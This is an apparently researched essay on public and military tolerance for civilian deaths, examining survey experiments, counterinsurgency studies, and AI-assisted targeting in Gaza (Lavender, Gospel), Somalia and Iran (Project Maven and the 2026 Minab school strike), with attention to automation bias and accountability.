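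The actual war with Iran in 2026 was much less popular than the hypothetical one in the experiment. *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026), a May poll by the Institute for Global Affairs, found that 62 per cent opposed a ground invasion and 55 per cent said it would be morally unacceptable to strike power, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians. *War with No Rally* (2026), a review of polls from the war's first two months, found none of the surge in support for a president that wars often bring. But Iran had not sunk an American aircraft carrier beforehand, as it does in later versions of the experiment, and Preble had suggested in 2017 that support for mass killing might depend on the enemy having struck first. News reports mostly blamed the war's unpopularity on petrol prices.

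The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Kettles of Hawks*, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In each country, a majority or close to it would back using nuclear weapons if they worked better than conventional ones, and support fell as the civilian toll rose. Israelis were the most willing and the British the least. In a related study of the United States, Britain and Israel, the same researchers found that Israelis were significantly more likely than the others to favor protecting their own soldiers over foreign civilians. Nationalism and beliefs about whether soldiers had consented to the risk accounted for some of the differences between individuals.

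### When killing civilians helps the enemy

An army may also spare civilians out of self-interest. Insurgents hide among civilians, so an army depends on local people to tell it who the insurgents are. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* explains that if the army kills the wrong people, the insurgents can offer the survivors protection. A victim's relative who might have reported a roadside bomb may then stay silent.

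In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro matched the places and dates of civilian deaths in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 with those of insurgent attacks. Attacks in a district tended to rise after the American-led coalition killed civilians there and to fall after insurgents did. This fits the idea that angry residents punish the side responsible by helping its enemy. But the reaction depended on local politics. Attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians in Sunni areas, where insurgents were most popular, and did not rise after the coalition killed civilians in areas of mixed population.

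*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), by Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas, found that American bombing shifted control of South Vietnamese hamlets towards the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Pilots mostly bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong, so comparing bombed hamlets with others could easily mislead. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, partly by comparing hamlets that had been similar before the bombing.

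*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), by Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, is a neater test of how bombing affected the insurgency in Vietnam. A crude American decision-support program turned the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number. Military planners saw only the rounded score, and a lower one made bombing more likely. A hamlet that scored 3.49 was therefore more likely to be bombed than one that scored 3.51, although the two were practically identical. The extra bombing increased Viet Cong activity.

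A study of Russia's war in Chechnya found the opposite. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian artillery often shelled villages almost at random, and Jason Lyall compared these villages with similar ones that were not shelled. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), he reported that insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others. The number of people killed by the shelling made no clear difference to later attacks.

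Lyall's comparison is strong because the shelling was so haphazard, and the result rules out any general law that killing civilians backfires. But the study measures attacks in the months after a bombardment, so it can't show whether the shelling helped Russia in the longer run. Russia also relied less on local goodwill than the coalition in Iraq did. Frightened villagers may have pressed the rebels to leave, but the attack figures alone can't establish this.

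In *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality*, Dill interviewed Afghans who had been through coalition attacks and found that some partly excused the coalition when they believed the harm was unintended and necessary. An army that explains a mistake and investigates it properly may therefore lose less support than one that denies it, even if the death toll is the same.

Valentino argues that many American officers now think large-scale killing of civilians usually makes an enemy fight harder, and that this belief helps explain why the United States stopped bombing whole populations. The officers seem to have drawn that belief from Iraq and Vietnam. It is less reassuring for a war between powerful states, because an air force attacking another country's missile factories needs little help from the people who live nearby, and their anger may do it no measurable harm.

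### Drones, autonomous weapons and public blame

A machine that fights in place of soldiers could affect these attitudes. People might accept it because it protects their own side, or reject it because they think a machine should not decide who dies. Michael Horowitz found some of both reactions in two US survey experiments, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Respondents became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when they heard that other countries or armed groups might do so.

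In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested several objections to autonomous weapons on Americans. Support depended significantly on whether people thought these weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition. If these findings are right, a military that convinces the public its autonomous weapons are accurate could remove much of the resistance, even if the weapons perform poorly in a real city.

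Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, showed 1,046 American adults descriptions of military strikes in which the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success varied at random. Expected civilian deaths had the strongest effect on support, ahead of the type of weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* adds that people favoured less deadly strikes even when these were less likely to succeed. They also ranked the weapons clearly, with cyber attacks the most acceptable and nuclear weapons the least. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, so their place in that ranking is unknown.

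*Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), a survey experiment by James Igoe Walsh, found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when autonomous weapons killed civilians, and also held the weapons' designers and programmers responsible. This is some evidence against the fear that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame, although people who blame a leader in a survey may not act to remove that leader from office. Allison and colleagues cite research showing that Americans tend to assume heavy collateral damage was intentional, so blaming a computer error may not be a very persuasive defence.

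A commander's conscience may respond differently. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a confident recommendation from software can make a strike feel like a technical result, even though the commander remains fully responsible for it. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding. But courts rarely hold states liable for deaths in combat, so conscience and public blame are a large part of what still deters armies from killing civilians. Software that weakens either would give an army less reason to avoid civilian deaths.

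### Which conditions matter most

Tolerance for civilian deaths rises most reliably when a state's own soldiers are in danger. Studies using invented wars show this directly, and it fits Downes's finding about wars of attrition, where the fear of losing adds to the pressure. Under the deployment rule for companies and armies, danger to soldiers and fear of losing both increase the gain from a strike. The rejected peace deal suggests that a desire for revenge can lead people to accept more civilian deaths than any such calculation would.

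It is less certain that people discount victims because they are foreign or far away. People strongly favour their compatriots when they have to choose directly between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives. But Johns and Davies found that civilian casualties lowered support for military action moderately and consistently, and that the victims' religion made little difference. Descriptions meant to humanise the victims mattered less than the number of deaths.

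The need for local support can lower tolerance for civilian deaths, at least in wars where an army depends on information from civilians. Publicity can also lower it. According to the War Prevention Initiative, reports of the lopsided civilian toll in Gaza in 2014 worsened American opinion of Israel, and criticism from American politicians had no additional effect. A state that depends on an ally for weapons has reason to worry about that ally's public opinion. Leaders, however, can raise tolerance. *Killing Machines* (2025) describes experiments from 2020 in which conservatives were more inclined than other Americans to disregard the law of war, and video clips of Donald Trump could strengthen this tendency.

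Replacing soldiers with machines could make an army more careful, because when no soldier is at risk, nobody has to choose between a soldier's life and a bystander's. Valentino thinks low American losses have already reduced the temptation to attack cities. But fewer losses also make it easier to keep fighting, and a state that fears defeat still has a reason to accept civilian deaths even when its soldiers are out of danger.

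## Israel's Lavender system and the number of civilians each strike could kill

Israel's bombing of Gaza after October 2023 is the best-documented case of an army raising its limit on civilian deaths while using software to find targets. On 7 October, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. A senior Israeli officer later said the army loosened its rules that day because it believed the country's existence was at risk. Studies of past wars suggest that such fear makes states accept more civilian deaths.

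Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from anonymous soldiers. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what the officers said. The New York Times and the Washington Post later interviewed many more people, who supported parts of the officers' account and complicated others.

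### How Lavender marked people

The army used a program called Lavender to list suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. According to the officers, Lavender used data on known members to identify characteristics they shared. It searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise the score.

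Officers chose the score above which a person became a target, and they repeatedly changed it. A senior officer, B., said that on days with too few targets they attacked at a lower cut-off because their superiors were shouting for more. At its peak, Lavender's list had 37,000 names. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said its training data labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. This made it more likely to flag other civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

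About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining why the program had chosen each person. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, enough to check that the target was a man, since the groups' military wings have no women. This check could not catch what he described as the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

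The Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets, rather than people. It combines the results of many algorithms, one of which searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vets each suggestion before a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", the army's list of approved targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and the Gospel produced 100 a day. That is about 700 times as many, though Kohavi was boasting and the figure doesn't show how many of the targets were sound. Another program, Fire Factory, helps plan the air strikes, and the army first used it in combat in 2021, according to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona.

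### From a name to a bombed house

Officers entered the marked names into tracking programs. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a man entered his family home. The army's surveillance could easily link people to houses, so it was simpler to bomb a suspect at home than to find him while he was fighting. The strikes usually came at night, when his family was also home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because attacks had decreased. According to UN figures that +972 cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families.

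Targeting people also makes it harder to warn civilians. A warning that lets a family leave also lets the wanted man escape, whereas a rocket launcher stays in the building. In 2014 the army phoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, and dropped a small warning projectile on his house. Everyone got out, including him. On 10 October 2023 the army bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting, killing him and 20 relatives, according to his brother.

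Three of +972's sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save the expensive guided ones. An unguided bomb could bring down a small house on everyone inside. A junior suspect in a tower block might be safer, because the army did not want to spend a guided bomb that could destroy a single floor. The IDF told the Guardian that most of its bombs were precision-guided, and that aircraft computers calculated where to release the others. Both accounts could be true, because the sources described only strikes on junior suspects. If the sources were right, the army used its least precise weapons on its least important targets, for which proportionality permits the fewest civilian deaths.

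### What the orders allowed

+972's sources said officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior fighter. They said the army had previously authorised no civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation led by Kingsley (2024), drew on military records and accounts from more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found written orders that largely match the sources' account.

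| Date | Rule reported by Kingsley |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often no expected civilian deaths, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike |
| 8 October | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | The army removes the daily limit |
| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 in strikes on low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
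| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes that endanger more than 10, except those on the most senior commanders |

The accounts differ on the exact limit. B. remembered it as 15 civilians per strike in the first week, then five, then higher again, while the order of 7 October set it at 20. The order also covered much more than the people on Lavender's lists, including small ammunition stores, lookouts and men suspected of changing money for Hamas. The IDF acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed, so the evidence for the higher limit is stronger than the evidence for most claims about the software.

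The army allowed far more civilian deaths when the target was a senior commander. B. said officers knew that a strike on a battalion commander on 2 December would kill over 100 civilians. Another source said the army had accepted about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who led a Hamas brigade. Kingsley confirmed that generals, and sometimes politicians, occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. General Peter Gersten, who helped run the American air campaign against Islamic State, said the limit on civilian deaths was typically zero for a low-level commander there and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

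A limit of 20 also protects people only if officers know how many are in the building. The army often didn't count them. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. In a hypothetical sector where 20 per cent of residents remained, a house with 16 people before the war would have an estimated three occupants. The Malaka family's house in Gaza City had 16 residents before the war, but dozens of relatives had taken shelter there. When the army bombed it on 16 November 2023, aiming at a tunnel, 52 people were inside, and at least 42 died by the surviving brothers' count.

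Officers sometimes made better estimates, for instance by hacking a suspect's phone to hear who was around him, but they rarely had time to do this for junior suspects. The estimates could also be hours old. In one attempt to kill a money changer, officers had last checked on him seven hours before the strike. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

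If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked 3,700 people who were not militants. The staff checked only a sample of several hundred names. If they checked 300, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number of wrong names could be between about 2,400 and 5,000. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an army, so a name that passed might still have belonged to a civilian.

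Lavender could make this many mistakes even if it rarely mistook a civilian for a militant. Apart from the people it listed correctly, Gaza had about 2.27 million people, and 3,700 is only about one in 600 of them. Militants were a small part of the population, so even this low error rate was enough to make a tenth of the list wrong. If the rate had doubled to about one in 300, the number of wrong names would have doubled to about 7,400.

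Lowering the cut-off will usually raise the error rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict cut-off gives 20,000 names, of which 10 per cent, or 2,000, are wrong. Officers then run short of targets and lower the cut-off, adding 17,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 25 per cent, or 4,250, are wrongly listed. The list now has 37,000 names and 6,250 mistakes, an error rate of about 17 per cent. The army's 90 per cent accuracy figure therefore applied only to the cut-off in use when its staff drew the sample, and B. said the cut-off changed all the time.

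### The army's account

The IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts connect existing intelligence. In a statement updated in October 2026, it says that neither Lavender nor the Gospel can be the only basis for choosing a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must investigate independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and a commander then decides whether to strike after weighing the expected civilian harm in each case. The IDF also says the Gospel reduces civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). This is possible in principle, since better intelligence can prevent mistakes.

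The army told the Guardian that it had no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to believe, because in a 2023 lecture the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a program that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit chose the threshold. He didn't name Lavender, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

The claim that analysts always checked probably describes the rules better than it describes what every unit did. At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied. In some units, officers accepted a man as a militant only if they had overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, according to three officers, it was enough that Lavender listed him. The IDF answered that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The Post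 reported that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully test these claims without access to the army's systems. The disagreement is also narrower than it appears, because the IDF do not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would be a problem even if an analyst reviewed every result.

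### Automation bias

One explanation for a 20-second check is automation bias, which can make people act on a machine's bad advice. The bias can get worse when the machine is usually right, because people stop looking for its mistakes. This seems to have happened in B.'s unit. He said officers had checked more carefully until they saw that Lavender was mostly "getting it right".

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for this bias in about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it 23 per cent of the time. When the suggestion was attributed to an AI, the chance of switching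 was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in it and 16 per cent for those with the most. Trust in the machine apparently rose with a little knowledge of AI and fell with more. But some of those who switched were correcting a mistake, so these figures measure reliance on the machine and not just bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets switched to an AI's wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9 per cent. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between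 the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials. Training may explain the cadets' better results, but they also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

People relied on the machine much more in a harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then asked them to remember how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, barely better than guessing. Their uncertainty resembles that of an officer who can't find out whether earlier identifications were right, although the images were not meant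 to look like real drone footage.

People may also misjudge how much they rely on machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advice on military ethics, no participant mentioned blindly following the machine, and several said they distrusted it on moral questions. Holbrook's participants might have said the same, so people's behavior when a machine contradicts them is better evidence of their reliance than their own explanations.

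In all three identification experiments, people formed their own view before they heard the machine's. Officers using Lavender got the name first and had little time to form a view, so the experiments may understate the problem. But an officer who accepts a name because of an order is not showing automation bias, as Kahn and colleagues point out. They blame senior commanders if procedures call for soldiers to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. They also cite the Post's investigation to argue that the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". The investigation only partly supports this. It found that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, but also that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

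The army probably had time for better checks. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 37,000 hours. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre. Working 12 hours a day, they could have done this in just over ten days. They had other targets to vet, and some names would have needed much longer than an hour. Even so, checking properly would have meant a delay of weeks, during which the army could still have attacked people whose names it had already confirmed.

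### Casualties and inquiries since 2024

More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months of bombing, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians. In January 2026 Israeli newspapers reported that military officials accepted the ministry's total of about 70,000 for the whole war. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, when the ministry's total was about 53,000. If those were the only fighters killed, 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The army disputed the figures, and the real share is probably lower because the army can't have identified every fighter it killed. If it had killed the roughly 20,000 fighters it claimed publicly, the share would be about 62 per cent. Neither estimate shows how many people died in strikes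 on targets identified by Lavender.

Official investigations have not settled this either. By December 2024 the army had dismissed two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike on foreign aid workers, and nobody had been charged. A military panel was examining hundreds of other strikes. In August 2025 the British monitoring group Action on Armed Violence reviewed 52 Israeli investigations into alleged wrongdoing in Gaza and the West Bank, and found that 46 had ended without a finding of fault or had no reported result. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects that finding, which concerns the conduct of the whole war. Eleven officers told the Times that when the army reviewed its strikes, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed.

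### Was it the orders or the software?

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, the cause was people setting the wrong rules rather than machines malfunctioning. The timing supports him, because the army raised the limit to 20 civilians per strike within hours of the Hamas attack, about two weeks before it let officers adopt Lavender's list without further checks. In October 2023 the monitoring group Airwars recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period anywhere. Many of these strikes must have hit targets unrelated to Lavender. One of +972's sources said that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after the first week or two, though another said the list expanded later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

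A hypothetical example also suggests that the limit on civilian deaths per strike mattered more than Lavender's errors. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 houses, each strike kills five bystanders, and 10 per cent of the men marked as targets are not militants. The strikes kill 5,000 bystanders and 100 wrongly marked men. A perfect list would prevent 100 strikes and save 600 civilians. Keeping the flawed list but restricting strikes so that they kill an average of one bystander each would save 4,000. Mistaken identification may be the main danger when the limit is close to zero, as it often was for American forces, but under a limit of 20, expected civilian deaths can easily outnumber those caused by mistaken identification.

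But a high limit on civilian deaths per strike has little effect without targets. The air force used up much of its target bank within days, according to 11 officers and officials. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the Gospel then refilled it, which let the bombing continue without a break. A short-lived limit of 500 civilian deaths a day would have allowed only 25 strikes a day at 20 deaths each, however many targets the software produced. Once the army removed that limit, every additional target could add up to 20 permitted deaths. Without the software, the army might have slowed the bombing or continued it with even poorer intelligence, so nobody can say how many deaths the software added.

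A large supply of targets could also have made restraint easier. An army with more targets than it can bomb can choose the ones with the fewest civilians nearby. One officer described doing something similar. When a strike would have exceeded the limit, he moved on to the next name, because another 36,000 were waiting. B. said that when the limit briefly fell to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could no longer bomb a house if the whole family was at home.

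## Project Maven from Somalia to the Minab school

The American military began using AI to look for targets in December 2017, almost six years before the war in Gaza. It first tried the software, known as Project Maven, in small campaigns against armed groups, including one in Somalia that few Americans noticed. By February 2026 it was using Maven to plan a full-scale air war against Iran. On the first day of that war, American missiles killed 157 people, most of them children, at a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Outsiders know a good deal about how that strike went wrong, but in Somalia they have counted civilian deaths without knowing which strikes involved the software.

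### What Maven does

The Pentagon set up Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project began with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Developers train this software on footage in which people have marked objects such as vehicles and buildings, and it can then mark similar objects in new footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept, reports that developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Google pulled out of the project in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir stepped in.

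Palantir's Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, radar data and written reports on one screen. Military staff can plan a strike on that screen by clicking and dragging, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. Maven is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because it does not fire anything itself.

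Computer vision can mistake one object for another or miss it. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The first models were worse, with accuracy in unfamiliar terrain below 30 per cent and at times below 10, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. These figures measure object recognition, not the share of strikes that hit the wrong target.

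A correct detection can also lead to a disastrous attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were trained on the compound, but Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected the vehicle, but computer vision couldn't determine whether the men inside were fighters.

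The shared screen draws on records that people wrote at different times, so it may show a target whose record is years out of date even if the image recognition makes no mistakes.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven arrived at Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017. The United States had been attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, for more than a decade. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the investigation, provides the first, second and fourth rows below. The third is derived from the first two.

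| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but strikes also became 2.4 times as frequent. If strikes had stayed as deadly on average as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 extra deaths, about 35 came from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 from the rise in deaths per strike.

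Deaths per strike seem to have risen because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians, not because those strikes killed more people each. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, with an average of 2.8 deaths each, compared with about 31 of the 153 later strikes (one in five), with an average of 2.5. American forces might have been misidentifying people more often or have become more willing to strike with civilians nearby, but the increase could also be due to chance. With so few strikes, a gap this large between the two shares would appear about a quarter of the time even if the true risk had stayed the same.

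A bigger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. It also relied more on private contractors.

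The timing suggests that the new rules affected the number of strikes more than Maven did. US Africa Command says it carried out around 15 strikes in Somalia in 2016, 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. The number more than doubled in 2017, when the rules changed and Maven was absent until December, and grew more slowly once Maven was in use. Maven could still have contributed to the later increases, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

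The looser rules also covered the last eight or nine months of the "before" period, so a simple comparison can't separate their effect from Maven's. Researchers would need to compare strikes that used the software with strikes under the same rules that did not, and the Pentagon rarely releases the information needed to tell them apart. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version that The Intercept published, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is true, but the data could not have shown such a benefit even if there was one. If the new rules alone made each strike 65 per cent deadlier, and Maven then cut deaths by a fifth, the result would be 0.39 × 1.65 × 0.8 = 0.51 deaths per strike, almost exactly what Airwars found.

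The American military's own count is too low to be useful. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and commando missions in Somalia over more than a decade. They were a woman and a child, killed near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. Airwars counts at least 104 deaths in just the four years in the table. The Pentagon's investigation of the El Buur strike, which The Intercept (2023) published, acknowledged both deaths but found that the military had followed its standard procedures. If so, the procedures themselves allowed the mistake, and a military that recognises only two deaths has little reason to look for flaws in them.

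Somalia may have suited the developers because mistakes there had few consequences for them. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven into military operations, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson adds that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". In the terms of the deployment rule, the internalised cost of a death was lower in Somalia, so the military could try less reliable software there.

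Companies also look for lenient places to test. Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revoked their registrations in December 2016, and one of them killed a pedestrian there in March 2018. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests about a week later, but no Somali official had the power to suspend Maven.

### How a school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its building had once belonged to the base. By 2026 it had its own walls and entrance, visible in satellite images, and a fair amount of information about the school was public, according to Semafor. An American intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note about them. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central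 failures: staff had missed this note, and the military's computer systems did not share information.

The target record therefore still described the site as an IRGC facility. A Bloomberg investigation, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, reported that Maven then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day of the war. With Maven, staff at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, took minutes to draw up target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's findings, says some of them trusted its recommendations too much. This sounds like the automation bias that officers described in Gaza. The chatbot Claude, which also ran inside Maven, apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school,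 according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon specialists whose job was to look for civilians near planned targets did not assess this site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. PressTV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the story. If the CNN report is right, the software had identified the outdated intelligence that led to the strike, and commanders chose to go ahead.

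The usual collateral damage estimate could not have compensated for the wrong label, because it depends on the target being identified correctly. An analyst would also have had no reason to delay the attack until night, when the classrooms would have been empty.

The missiles struck on the morning of Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. The provincial governor put the time at around 10:45 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that American warships fire from hundreds of miles away, and no country in the war other than the United States is known to have them. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to an interior prayer room after the first explosion and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

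A United Nations fact-finding mission gives a slightly different account. It found that one missile struck the lower floor and, shortly afterwards, a second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. In both accounts, the second missile killed children who were trying to escape the first.

The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Fifteen of the children were six years old, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Earlier reports gave totals as high as 175, and the local prosecutor counted 156. AP (2026) called the strike the deadliest reported in the war.

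### The UN finding and the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry

The UN mission found in its September 2026 report that the school building "was the intended point of impact", as quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). This ruled out the possibility that the weapon had missed another target. Amnesty International had earlier found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the IRGC compound next door. The weapons worked as designed, so the main thing to explain is the choice of target.

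The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Although the strike was precise, the law of war treats any attack that is not directed at a specific military objective as indiscriminate, and a school that pupils are using is not such an objective. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) explains that the mission based its finding on a reckless failure to verify the target.

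An army can breach its duty to take precautions through carelessness alone, but to convict an individual of a war crime, a court usually has to establish what that person knew or intended. Whether recklessness is enough is disputed. Someone who sincerely believed that the building was a barracks has a defence that the state may not have. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The mission wrote to Washington three times without getting an answer, according to Shalev, so it had to use images, munitions and witnesses to infer what American planners knew.

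The mission also examined a strike on the same day in Lamerd, another town in southern Iran. An American missile scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and nearby homes, killing 22 civilians. According to Rona, the mission judged this attack disproportionate because the weapon spreads fragments over a wide area. Correcting the record for the school in Minab would not have prevented these deaths.

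Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told *60 Minutes* in March that the Pentagon was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The military has not formally accepted responsibility. Hegseth's statement may be sincere, because planners who mistake a school for a barracks are not deliberately targeting civilians, but it does not show how carefully they checked.

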